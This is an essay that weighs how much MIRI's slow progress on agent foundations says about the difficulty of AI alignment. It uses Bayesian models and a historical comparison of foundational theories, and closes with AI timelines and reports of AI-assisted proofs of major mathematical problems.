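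He also accused Yudkowsky of moving from doubts about an easy solution to doubts about any solution. A flaw in the current version of an idea doesn't rule out versions that later researchers might find. For example, the Löbian obstacle from MIRI's own research doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

### Does MIRI's failure count against its successors?

In the first version of his plan, from December 2021, Wentworth gave himself a better than even chance of solving alignment in time. He thought MIRI's slow progress was only weak evidence that he would fail, because MIRI had been asking slightly different questions. MIRI asked how to build an AI with particular safety properties, whereas he wanted a theory of every kind of agent, including bacteria, cats and markets. For example, MIRI studied successors as proof systems that prove things about other proof systems. Wentworth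 would have started with living things that copy themselves imperfectly, so he could check the theory against evolution.

Scott Garrabrant, then at MIRI, disagreed in the comments. He said MIRI had always been trying to understand agency in general. Its researchers had studied agents that rely on proof because those were the ones they could say something definite about, and they knew that real agents looked very different.

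Garrabrant thought Wentworth should take MIRI's lack of progress at least as seriously as he would take half as many years of failure with his own approach. But he added that this "isn't *that* large an update". Over the previous decade, MIRI had averaged about four agent foundations researchers whose work was public enough for outsiders to judge. Garrabrant found it plausible that Wentworth's goal would receive considerably more attention in the next decade, even after adjusting for the quality of the researchers.

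Wentworth replied that all of this sounded right. The agreement is informative because the two had been arguing about what MIRI's work showed. But each also endorsed the other's research, so neither was neutral.

Kosoy has a similar explanation for MIRI's difficulties. In *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023), Kosoy calls modelling reasoning as formal proof a mistake that "plagues much of MIRI's research". This explains MIRI's earlier years better than its later ones. Logical induction already went beyond proof, and Garrabrant told Wentworth that the team had since moved towards embedded agents and then abstraction.

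### How large is the update?

In a simple model, every researcher-year has the same small chance of solving the problem, and a solution takes an average of *T* researcher-years. The chance of having no solution after *n* researcher-years is then e<sup>−*n*/*T*</sup>. Suppose that, before work begins, *T* is equally likely to be 100, 1,000 or 10,000. A team of four working for ten years puts in 40 researcher-years. The table shows how the probabilities of these three values change if the team fails, and after another 60 researcher-years without success.

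| | *T* = 100 | *T* = 1,000 | *T* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no solution after 40 researcher-years | 67% | 96% | 99.6% |
| Probability at the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Probability after 40 fruitless researcher-years | 26% | 37% | 38% |
| Probability after 100 fruitless researcher-years | 16% | 40% | 44% |

Even if the problem needed only 100 researcher-years on average, MIRI had a two-thirds chance of failing. If averages of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years seemed equally likely at first, 100 researcher-years without a solution would halve the probability of the lowest estimate but would hardly help to distinguish 1,000 from 10,000. It would take about 2,560 researcher-years without a solution, or 640 years for a team of four, to make 10,000 ten times as likely as 1,000.

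The difference between those two cases matters in practice because a field of 500 people, about the size of iterative alignment, would take two years to put in 1,000 researcher-years and 20 years to put in 10,000.

If Wentworth counts MIRI's decade at half its length, as Garrabrant suggested, he has 20 fruitless researcher-years to consider, and the probabilities become 29%, 35% and 36%. Christiano's objection weakens the evidence further. If there was only a 20% chance that MIRI's team could have solved the problem at all, then even after the full 40 researcher-years the probabilities are 32%, 34% and 34%, almost unchanged from where they started.

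### Other starting points

The result depends on what one believed beforehand.

| Values of *T* | Probabilities at the start | After 40 fruitless researcher-years | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 70%, 20%, 10% | 62%, 25%, 13% | 48%, 34%, 18% |
| 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 10%, 20%, 70% | 7%, 20%, 73% | 4%, 20%, 76% |
| 10, 100, 1,000 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1%, 41%, 58% | 0%, 29%, 71% |

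After 100 researcher-years without a solution, the optimist in the first row still thinks 100 is the most likely value, and the pessimist in the second row has learned very little. Only someone who thought ten researcher-years might be enough has to change their mind much, and they can still believe the problem needs only 100.

The problem might also be impossible to solve. If we initially assign a 10% probability to that and 30% to each of the three values in the first table, the probability that it is impossible rises to 11% after 40 fruitless researcher-years and 13% after 100.

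Since MIRI's failure changes these numbers so little, other evidence about difficulty matters more. One commenter on Christiano's article argued that human minds routinely cope with a change of ontology, since children stay excited about animals after they learn about cells, and physicists still love their families. Another commenter replied that nobody chose what people would care about, whereas an AI's designers have to make it care about something in particular.

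### Other models of difficulty

The assumption that a problem has a constant chance of being solved each year has some support from mathematics. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures listed on Wikipedia, 60 of which mathematicians had settled. A constant chance of 1% a year, or an average wait of 100 years, fitted the data reasonably well.

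But three other distributions fitted about as well. The number of mathematicians had also grown over the period, and the list probably left out many conjectures that people settled within a few decades, since those seldom become famous. Hisano and Sornette thought the data were too limited for a meaningful conclusion. Their rate is also per calendar year and doesn't account for how many people were working on a conjecture, so we can't use it to estimate *T*.

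The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), by Cotton-Barratt, uses a different model, in which solving a problem takes a fixed but unknown amount of work. If people don't know even the order of magnitude of that amount, Cotton-Barratt suggests treating every doubling of effort within some plausible range as equally likely to bring success.

Suppose the range is 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. The median estimate starts at 1,000, rises to 2,000 after 40 fruitless researcher-years, and reaches about 3,200 after 100. The estimate changes more than in the first model because the new range allows for a solution in 10 to 40 researcher-years. If the range started at 100 instead, the first 40 fruitless researcher-years would not change the estimate.

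Someone with no idea what range of difficulty is plausible could use a Pareto distribution, which Benja Fallenstein and a co-author proposed for the difficulty of building general AI. In this model, the chance that a problem needs at least *m* times the effort already spent is *m*<sup>−α</sup>, where α has to be estimated from other problems. If α is 0.5, a problem still unsolved after 40 researcher-years has a 20% chance of needing more than 1,000 in total. After 100 researcher-years, the chance is 32%. Someone who starts with no idea of the range therefore cannot conclude from a small failed effort that a problem is enormously hard.

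### If the solution has many steps

Theories usually develop in stages, so it may be wrong to assume a constant chance of complete success. Suppose the solution requires ten steps in order, each taking a tenth of *T* on average. Even if *T* is 100, the chance of finishing all ten within 40 researcher-years is less than 1%. MIRI's failure to finish would then be worthless as evidence, and the number of steps it completed would be more informative.

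| Steps completed in 40 researcher-years | *T* = 100 | *T* = 1,000 | *T* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 41% | 58% |
| One | 19% | 71% | 10% |
| Two | 73% | 27% | 0.4% |

In this model, two results can greatly change how likely each case is. The hardest case is already unlikely if logical induction was a step towards a solution, but it is the most likely of the three if logical induction was a good theorem that doesn't help solve the problem. People may therefore disagree about how hard alignment is because they disagree about which results count as steps. The exact percentages depend on the assumption of ten equal steps, which nobody can check.

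### If the approach was wrong

A failed attempt may also mean that the researchers chose a bad approach. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) analyses this ambiguity in an economic model. A problem-solver divides effort among several approaches and can pay to think of new ones. Some approaches are flawed and will never work. The others succeed at a rate that depends on whether the problem is easy or hard, which the solver doesn't know.

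Suppose a problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each approach to it has a 20% chance of being sound. A sound approach takes an average of 20 researcher-years to succeed if the problem is easy and 500 if it is hard. If a team spends 40 researcher-years on one approach without success, the probability that the problem is hard rises only from 50% to 54%, while the probability that the approach is sound falls from 20% to 11.7%.

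Suppose the solver spends another 40 researcher-years on a second approach, which also fails. The probability that the problem is hard rises to 59%. The probability that the first approach is sound also rises slightly, to 12.3%, because the problem's difficulty is now a more likely explanation for that approach's failure.

Wu proves that the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to old ones. If the solver knew how hard the problem was, it would never make sense to return to an abandoned approach. The work on reflective oracles looks like a successful return, since Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues went back to a method that had fallen just short in 2016.

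### What does it show that some researchers carried on?

A small team's failure shows very little by itself, because the people who stay in a field tend to be optimistic about it. Kosoy gives confidence in her own agenda as one of two reasons for being more optimistic than Yudkowsky. Wentworth told Garrabrant that he had seen "firsthand" how tractable the problem became when he worked on agency directly. They know their own work best, but they are also the most likely to have overestimated it.

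Suppose 30 people study a problem, and each decides independently whether to continue. Each has a 20% chance of continuing if the problem is tractable and a 10% chance if it isn't. The chance that at least one person continues is then 99.9% if the problem is tractable and 96% if it isn't. The fact that some researchers are still optimistic is therefore almost no evidence that the problem is tractable.

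The proportion who stay is more informative. If six of the 30 continue, that favours tractability by nearly 4 to 1, and if only three continue, that favours intractability by 3 to 1. Nobody has counted how many stay in agent foundations, and the count would be hard to interpret anyway, since people also leave because they run out of money or prefer to work on policy.

Teams can also persist for financial reasons. Wu studies an entrepreneur funded by an investor and finds that the entrepreneur spends too long on each approach and tries too few new ones. Both want to succeed as soon as possible, but the entrepreneur receives only part of the reward. Alignment researchers don't work for a share of the profits, so the result may not apply to them. Still, a small group that depends on grants for a particular agenda could have similar reasons not to abandon it.

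### When do new results count?

A new theorem shows that the problem is tractable only if the theorem shortens the path to a solution. By that standard, Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem is probably stronger evidence than a result about agents that meet the same predictor repeatedly, because it keeps more of the difficulty of MIRI's original problem. But even a result on the right problem may not be needed for the solution.

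Progress is also hard to recognise from outside. In a comment on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, one reader worried that most people could not tell whether apparent progress on alignment was real or fake. The reader thought that if MIRI proved wrong about how hard genuine progress is, people should also trust its other views less. By the same reasoning, people should trust the optimists' other views less if progress fails to appear.

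Some optimists made forecasts that allow such a test. In December 2021, Wentworth expected that within about five years the field would know which questions to ask and which tools to use, or that he at least would have a workable framework. He also hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions ready to demonstrate by mid-2022, so that engineers could apply them to neural networks.

Those five years are almost up. Wentworth and Lorell have their theorem about natural latents, but in their 2025 plan they still call the question of how networks represent abstractions wide open. Wentworth said his five-year estimate was partly a gut feeling. Even so, these delays are stronger evidence against his optimism than the lack of a complete solution is, because he expected to reach these goals soon.

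Altair's forecast, which runs to about the end of 2027, is still open.

Continued failure would count against the optimists, but slowly. With their current 13 to 15 people, the small groups would take four to five years to put in another 60 researcher-years. If those years also produced nothing useful, the probabilities in the first model would move from 26%, 37% and 38% to 16%, 40% and 44%.

### How independent are the attempts?

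The hundred research programmes that Soares wished for would improve the odds only if they were fairly uncorrelated. If each had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 63%. If they were really ten groups of ten, and each group's programmes succeeded or failed together, the chance would be less than 10%.

Many researchers still working on agent foundations have ties to MIRI, and several groups share funders. They read the same essays and often start from the same list of problems. If that list leaves out something important, they may all miss it. Adding another group with the same training therefore improves the chances of success less than its size suggests.

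The same connections make continued failure weaker evidence that the problem is hard. If ten groups fail because they share one mistaken assumption, only one approach has failed. Adding researchers with different training would improve the chances of success, and if they also failed, that would be stronger evidence that the problem is hard.

Even groups with nothing else in common are not fully independent, because they face the same problem. In Wu's model, whether one approach is sound doesn't affect whether another is. But failure with one approach still makes the others look less promising, because it raises the probability that the problem is hard.

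### The case for a larger update

The best argument for taking MIRI's failure more seriously is the quality of its researchers. Wentworth called MIRI the best organisation at this kind of work and described much of its research as "downright brilliant", though he argued that its slow progress was weak evidence. If each of the four researchers did as much as ten typical ones, their decade of work equals 400 typical researcher-years. The probabilities for the three values of *T* in the first model then become 1%, 41% and 58%. Garrabrant thought it was hard to know how to adjust for researchers' quality, and a factor of ten is generous.

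MIRI also made its problems easier than the real ones. It studied agents with unlimited computing power and accepted methods far too slow to use. Its researchers could choose whichever questions looked most promising, and they chose agents that rely on proof because they could say the most about them. If talented people fail at simplified problems they picked themselves, the full problem is probably harder still. An optimist can blame the simplifications, as Kosoy blames formal proof, but then has to explain why better ones should be easy to find.

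MIRI also changed its approach several times. Garrabrant divided its work on agency into three eras, named after Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and himself, with an almost complete change of people between them. In the example based on Wu's model, 40 fruitless researcher-years on a single approach raise the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 54%. If the team instead spends ten fruitless researcher-years on each of four unrelated approaches, the probability rises to 58%. The difference is small, and MIRI's approaches were less independent than this calculation assumes, since Garrabrant thought all three eras had roughly the same aim.

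One could also count the work of people outside MIRI. Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem since 1969, and economists have studied how players learn to predict one another since at least 1993. Most of them were not looking for the general method MIRI wanted, so only part of their effort counts. But for decisions among predictors, the total is surely much more than 40 researcher-years, so the lack of an agreed answer is stronger evidence that the problem is hard. Natural abstraction has had far less attention. Only a handful of people have ever worked on it full time, so its open questions may still be open simply because so few people have tried to answer them.

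## How long have foundational mathematical theories taken to mature?

MIRI worked on agent foundations for about a decade without completing a theory. The history of mathematics gives some idea of whether that is slow, but the answer depends heavily on which theories one compares it with and when one starts counting.

For each theory, a simple comparison needs the date when somebody clearly stated the problem and the date when somebody published definitions that later researchers could build on and mostly didn't have to replace. A date for early practical use helps show whether anyone was waiting for the theory.

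| Theory | Problem stated | Lasting definitions | Wait in years | Early practical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | 1976, Diffie and Hellman | 1982, Goldwasser and Micali | 6 | 1990s, secure websites |
| Computability | 1928, Hilbert and Ackermann | 1936, Church and Turing | 8 | 1940s, electronic computers |
| Statistical learning theory | 1971, Vapnik and Chervonenkis | 1984, Valiant | 13 | 1990s, text and image classifiers |
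| Information theory | 1928, Hartley | 1948, Shannon | 20 | 1960s, space probes |
| Game theory | 1928, von Neumann | 1950, Nash | 22 | 1990s, auctions of radio spectrum |
| Control theory | 1868, Maxwell | 1892, Lyapunov | 24 | 1788, steam engines |
| Calculus | 1684, Leibniz | 1821, Cauchy | 137 | 18th century, mechanics |
| Probability | 1654, Pascal and Fermat | 1933, Kolmogorov | 279 | 1671, life annuities |

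The eight theories took a median of 21 years to mature. Six took 24 years or less, but calculus and probability took so much longer that the mean is 64 years.

Some of these dates need explaining. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman asked how strangers could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key, and Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined what it means for such a system to be secure. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out when a sample is a reliable guide to new cases, and Leslie Valiant added the requirement that a computer be able to learn in a reasonable time. John von Neumann asked how to play any game of strategy but solved only games between two players with opposite interests. John Nash's equilibrium covers any number of players. James Clerk Maxwell asked when a governor, which regulates an engine's speed, will settle instead of swinging back and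 forth, and Aleksandr Lyapunov gave a general definition of stability.

Good methods can take decades to follow from good definitions. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a maximum rate at which messages can get through with almost no errors. His proof showed that codes close to this limit exist, but didn't provide a usable one. Engineers had practical codes long before 1993, but none came close to the limit until that year, 45 years after the proof. Logical induction is at a similar stage, since its algorithm exists but is far too slow to run.

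### A fast case: computability

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide, in finitely many steps, whether any given formula of elementary logic is true under every interpretation of its symbols. For example, "Everything is either red or not red" is true whatever "red" means. Such a procedure would also have shown whether a mathematical statement follows from a given list of axioms, so Hilbert's school considered finding one the main problem of mathematical logic.

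Logicians at first seemed to be getting closer to a general procedure for the Entscheidungsproblem, as they found procedures for several restricted kinds of formula, including those with at most two variables. But by 1927 von Neumann suspected that no general procedure existed, though he had no idea how anyone could prove it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*, he called the problem "far too difficult" in 1931. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing solved it five years later by proving that no general procedure exists.

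One can show that a procedure exists by producing it, but showing that none exists requires a definition of a procedure, and nobody had one. Soare (2008), in *The Interplay Between Computability and Incomputability*, describes how Church proposed a definition in 1934, based on his own formal system. Kurt Gödel, the leading logician of the day, called it "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church then switched to a definition based on Gödel's work and used it to prove that no general procedure exists. Gödel still was not convinced that the definition covered everything people mean by a procedure.

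Turing had heard about the problem in lectures at Cambridge in 1935, far from Church's group at Princeton. He started from what a person does when calculating, and described a machine that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. He argued that such a machine could do any calculation a person could do by following rules. Gödel accepted this immediately, even though Turing's definition picked out exactly the same functions as Church's. He had wanted a reason to believe that the definition was the right one, which a proof that the two definitions were equivalent could not give him.

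Once there is a definition, the impossibility proof is short. In modern terms, suppose a procedure could tell from any program's code whether the program will ever print a 0. Someone could then write a program that runs the procedure on its own code, prints a 0 if the answer is no, and never prints one if the answer is yes. Either answer would be wrong, so there is no such procedure. A formula of logic can describe what a program does, so a general procedure for logic could also tell whether a program will print a 0, and therefore can't exist either.

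Few people did this work. Soare names five major figures in the years after 1931, four of them under thirty. If all five had worked on nothing else until 1936, they would have put in 25 researcher-years, compared with about 40 for MIRI's team. The 25 excludes Hilbert's school, which stated the problem and solved the special cases.

Logicians could have settled sooner whether a general procedure can decide if any logical statement is valid. A theorem Gödel published in 1931 already implied that no such procedure exists, but nobody noticed until the 1960s.

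### A slow case: calculus

Calculus finds rates of change. To find how fast *x*² grows, one increases *x* by a small amount *h* and divides the resulting increase in *x*² by *h*. This gives 2*x* + *h*, and dropping the *h* leaves 2*x*. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley pointed out that this reasoning contradicts itself, because one can divide by *h* only if it is not zero and drop it only if it is.

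No eighteenth-century mathematician gave Berkeley an adequate answer. Grabiner (1983), in *Who Gave You the Epsilon?*, explains that few spent much time looking for one, because calculus worked. Mathematicians used it to solve the equations for vibrating strings and planetary motion, and their results were usually right.

Leonhard Euler, for example, found the sum of the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … by applying a rule for polynomials to an infinite series, without proof that the rule still held. The rule is that if a polynomial's constant term is 1, the reciprocals of its roots add up to minus the coefficient of its linear term. Euler applied it to 1 − *u*/6 + *u*²/120 − …, a series he derived from the sine function, which equals zero when *u* is π², 4π², 9π² and so on. The rule gives 1/π² + 1/(4π²) + 1/(9π²) + … = 1/6, so the original series adds up to π²/6, or about 1.645. Anyone could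 check this answer by adding up enough terms.

Interest in foundations grew towards the end of the eighteenth century. Some leading mathematicians felt that the existing methods had almost reached their limit. In 1784 Joseph-Louis Lagrange and his colleagues at the Berlin Academy offered a prize for a clear account of the foundations of calculus, but no entry satisfied him. Mathematicians were also starting to earn their living by teaching instead of serving at royal courts, and teaching made them think about what the basic concepts meant. Augustin-Louis Cauchy's 1821 textbook came out of his lectures to engineering students in Paris.

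Cauchy also had tools that Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz had lacked. Eighteenth-century mathematicians had become skilled at working with inequalities because they needed to know how far an approximation might be from the true value. They took a given number of terms of a series and calculated the largest possible error. Cauchy instead started with a permitted error and asked how many terms were enough. For the series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, ten terms bring the total within 0.001 of 1. The series has the sum 1 because, for every permitted error, however small, some number of terms is enough.

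The same idea resolves Berkeley's objection. When *x* is 3, the ratio is 6 + *h*. Saying that the rate of change is 6 means that the ratio can be kept as close to 6 as desired by making *h* small enough, but not zero.

Historians disagree about how much of this Cauchy had in mind. Grabiner credits him with the first proofs of the modern kind. *A Two-Track Tour of Cauchy's Cours* (Katz, 2021) sets out a rival reading, in which Cauchy based his work on infinitely small quantities and meant them literally. His textbook also states a theorem that looks false to a modern reader: if infinitely many continuous functions add up to a definite total at every point, the total is continuous too. Niels Henrik Abel pointed out exceptions in 1826, but Cauchy didn't publish a corrected version until 1853.

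### Why was one so much faster?

Answering the precise question in computability required finding a definition, but people could get the answers they wanted from calculus without one. The long wait for a rigorous calculus therefore reflects priorities more than difficulty, although Grabiner thinks the rigorous version was probably also very hard to find. She argues that wanting rigour would not have been enough without the mathematics of inequalities, which people had developed for other reasons.

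The researchers of the 1930s had the tools they needed almost from the start. Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, the basis for constructing a program that contradicts any prediction about itself, dated from the nineteenth century. Gödel showed in 1931 how to represent statements about a formal system as statements about numbers.

Agent foundations resembles both cases in part. AI companies can build useful systems without a definition of agency, as Euler could use infinite series without a theory of them. But MIRI wanted to know how a system would behave in situations where nobody could safely test it, so it could not rely on checking the answer afterwards, as Euler did. For that purpose, definitions are as hard to avoid as they were for Church and Turing. Hilbert and Ackermann's problem, however, was precise before the search for definitions began, whereas much of the work in agent foundations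 is still to make the questions precise.

### What happens when the dates move?

Most of the dates in the table are debatable, most clearly those for probability. In the 1710s, Jacob Bernoulli and Abraham de Moivre defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally likely cases. Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, note that this definition served for 200 years. If the theory is considered mature from that definition onward, it took about 60 years to mature rather than 279.

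Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 book was itself a synthesis. His colleague Maurice Fréchet thought all the elements had been available since 1909, and that Kolmogorov's achievement was to bring them together and show that nothing more was needed. But the book left gaps for a new generation to fill. For example, its treatment of conditional probability was inadequate for some of the random processes that mathematicians were beginning to study.

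Shortening probability's wait to 60 years leaves the median at 21 years, because probability is still one of the slowest cases. Changing any one theory's wait to a value in the table below, with the others unchanged, gives a median between 16.5 and 23 years. Choosing every date to shorten the waits, or every date to lengthen them, changes the median much more.

| Theory | Short wait | Long wait |
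|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | 6 (1976 to 1982) | 12 (from secret British research in 1970) |
| Computability | 6 (to Church's first definition in 1934) | 41 (from Ernst Schröder's version of the problem in 1895) |
| Statistical learning theory | 13 (1971 to 1984) | 26 (from Frank Rosenblatt's learning machine in 1958) |
| Information theory | 9 (from a letter in which Shannon described the problem in 1939) | 24 (from Harry Nyquist's work on telegraphs in 1924) |
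| Game theory | 6 (from von Neumann and Morgenstern's book in 1944) | 112 (from Antoine-Augustin Cournot's study of rival firms in 1838) |
| Control theory | 9 (to Edward Routh's test for stability in 1877) | 92 (to Rudolf Kálmán's general theory in 1960) |
| Calculus | 37 (from the Berlin prize in 1784) | 188 (to precise definitions of the real numbers in 1872) |
| Probability | 33 (from Hilbert's call for axioms in 1900) | 439 (from Luca Pacioli's puzzle about an interrupted game in 1494) |
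| **Median** | **9** | **67** |

Reasonable choices of date can therefore put the median anywhere from 9 to 67 years. With the short waits, five of the eight theories matured within ten years, compared with none with the long waits. The wait for calculus could be even longer, since Abraham Robinson made infinitely small quantities rigorous only in 1960, 276 years after Leibniz first published his method.

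People also choose these dates with hindsight. Hilbert and Ackermann's book looks like the beginning of computability because Church and Turing answered its question. If they had failed and somebody had succeeded in 1990 with a different question, historians might choose a different starting date.

### What is missing from the table?

The most serious omission is theories that failed. From 1919 Richard von Mises developed a rival foundation for probability, based on infinite sequences of results that he called collectives. In a collective, the frequency of each result settles to a fixed value, and a gambler cannot change that value by choosing which trials to bet on. Several mathematicians joined the effort. But in 1939 Jean Ville showed that a gambler who also varied the size of the bets might still beat a collective. According to Shafer and Vovk, this refuted the claim that collectives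 could serve as a foundation for probability.

Von Mises's twenty years of work on collectives proved useful. Kolmogorov followed him closely when explaining how probability applies to the real world, and Ville's gambler resembles the traders in logical induction. But the table lists only finished theories, so it leaves out collectives. If it left out two failures like this one, the median wait for all ten attempts would be 23 years. With four failures, it would be about 80 years. With eight, there would be no median, because only half of the attempts would have succeeded.

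The table also omits slow modern theories. Physicists began to develop quantum field theory in the late 1920s. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving a problem that includes rigorously constructing one important kind of quantum field theory. The table's newer cases look fast partly because a theory proposed in 1930 that takes 150 years to mature could not be on it yet.

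A year in the seventeenth century represented much less mathematical work than a year does now, because there were few professional mathematicians. Without calculus and probability, which both began then, the median falls to between 16 and 17 years. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models have solved more than half of a set of research-level problems, so years may soon be an even worse measure of effort.

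The later theories also built on the earlier ones. Shannon used probability theory to define information, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis used it to study samples. Von Neumann worked on both game theory and Hilbert's problem. The eight cases are therefore not independent. Researchers in agent foundations can use nearly all of these theories, which should speed up their work, but that advantage is hard to measure.

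In several cases, useful practice came before the theory. James Watt put governors on steam engines 80 years before Maxwell analysed them, and the Dutch statesman Johan de Witt calculated the prices of life annuities in 1671. Where practice already worked well, the theory may have taken a long time only because nobody was in a hurry to develop it.

Famous conjectures seem to take longer to resolve. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that about half of a set of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia remained unsolved after 117 years. At that rate, mathematicians settle 6% of them within ten years. Hisano and Sornette's estimate of 1% a year, from a similar list, implies about 10%.

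But Bergal warns that the result is probably biased, because people remember some conjectures more than others. A conjecture also stays fixed, whereas people building a theory can change their definitions, or even the question, when they get stuck. This makes it easier for them to succeed, but also harder to tell whether they have.

### Where does agent foundations belong?

Agent foundations has at least three plausible starting dates. In 1944 von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed axioms for rational preferences, which became the basis of expected utility theory. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method of prediction that considers every computer program, and AIXI later combined this idea with expected utility. In 2013 MIRI made agent foundations its main focus.

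| Starting date | Years until 2026 | Theories in the first table that took no longer | How much longer the others took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 82 | 6 of 8 | 55 and 197 years |
| 1964 | 62 | 6 of 8 | 75 and 217 years |
| 2013 | 13 | 3 of 8 | 7 to 266 years, with a median of 11 |

If agent foundations began in 1944 or 1964, it is already slow to mature, and only calculus and probability took longer. If it began in 2013, its progress is not unusual.

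The later date fits the rule better. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, and later Solomonoff, described an agent that stands outside the world it acts on. They largely solved that problem, and the problems on MIRI's list arise where their solutions stop working. But some of MIRI's problems are older than MIRI. Philosophers have debated Newcomb's problem for 57 years, since 1969. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking asked how someone who does not know all the consequences of their beliefs should assign probabilities. Logical induction appeared 49 years after that, but only two years after Soares and Fallenstein published their agenda.

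The six problems may therefore need separate time estimates. A theory that had to solve all of them would be finished only when the slowest one was solved, so it would probably take longer than the typical theory in the table, since most of those answered one main question.

AFFINE's organisers think that nobody has yet stated alignment's main problems precisely. If they are right, agent foundations is where computability was before Hilbert and Ackermann posed the decision problem in 1928, and the table doesn't show how long that stage lasts. Schröder had posed a version of the problem 33 years earlier, and Leibniz had dreamed of a machine for settling mathematical questions as early as the seventeenth century.

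Agent foundations started in 2013, and a decade without lasting definitions is normal for a foundational theory. Six of the eight theories in the first table were unfinished after ten years, and all eight eventually succeeded. A theory that will never succeed would also be unfinished, so someone who initially gave agent foundations a 50% chance of permanent failure should now raise that to 57%. Using the short waits raises it to 73%, while using the long waits leaves it at 50%.

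The decade is better evidence against a quick success. Public-key cryptography and computability each took less than ten years once someone had stated the problem clearly. Agent foundations has already taken longer, unless its problem has not yet been stated clearly. Of the five theories that took more than 13 years, the fastest took 20, which would mean 2033 for a theory begun in 2013.

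## Could the theory be ready before transformative AI?

Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Many researchers who think alignment is solvable accept that a correct theory of it could still arrive too late to make the first such systems safe. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo asked when people would need a solution. Kosoy replied that having one in five years would be better than in ten, and ten would be better than twenty. She expected dangerous AI to be decades away, but thought people could plausibly build highly capable agents by trial and error long before they understood how to align them.

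Soares called alignment a normal scientific problem and guessed that solving it would take a century. Christiano thinks nobody knows how hard alignment is, and he now sees a high risk that AI will take over within three years.

### How much time is left?

Christiano gave his warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, as Forbes Australia reported. The same month, Digg reported an estimate by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, for "minimal AGI", roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) about a harder milestone.

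| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takes over | High risk within three years |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Median superforecaster | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Median expert | The same | 2050 |

The panel's dates assume that the milestone comes this century. Its members answered in April and May, before AI solved several famous mathematical problems. The forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because an AI could match ordinary people, or be dangerous, well before it outperformed nine in ten professionals in every desk job. A theory finished ten years from now would arrive more than a decade before the panel's milestone but about nine years after Legg's.

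Few theorists have said when they expect to finish. Kosoy once predicted that researchers would, more likely than not, have "pretty good theory in a decade" to explain why deep learning works as well as it does. She gave no date for a theory of rational agents, but said she had a model of what it would look like and a concrete path towards it.

Even the forecast about deep learning may be too optimistic. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* credits two approaches to studying very large networks, mean-field theory and Tensor Programs, with steady progress and with predictions that later held up in practice. But like older theories, neither explains why networks flexible enough to memorise random data still generalise from real data, which is the question Kosoy most wants answered.

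### What AI can now prove

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found a new result on a related problem in the attempt. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the count of primes below a given number can stray from a standard estimate. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier.

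Three months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

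Other results soon followed. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, in September, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution in November. On 24 November OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One is an algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many edges one must follow to get from one corner of a high-dimensional shape to another. On 4 December, as GeekRadar reported, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match an ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

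### Can AI help before anyone has the right definitions?

All of these problems were stated precisely before any AI worked on them, but much of agent foundations has not been. Computability theory had the same problem in 1930. If logicians had had a machine that could settle any precisely stated question, they still could not have asked it whether a general decision procedure for logic exists, because nobody had defined "procedure". Once Church and Turing had proposed their definitions, the machine could have proved that no such procedure exists, but it could not have settled Gödel's doubts about whether Church's definition was the right one.

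*Theory uplift differentially benefits safety* makes the optimistic case. It forecasts that by early 2027 an AI will answer almost any well-specified mathematical question more efficiently than nearly all experts. Researchers who can easily find out what a definition implies can discard bad definitions sooner. For example, decision theorists could work out how agents would behave in far more situations, and moral philosophers could test the consequences of their theories.

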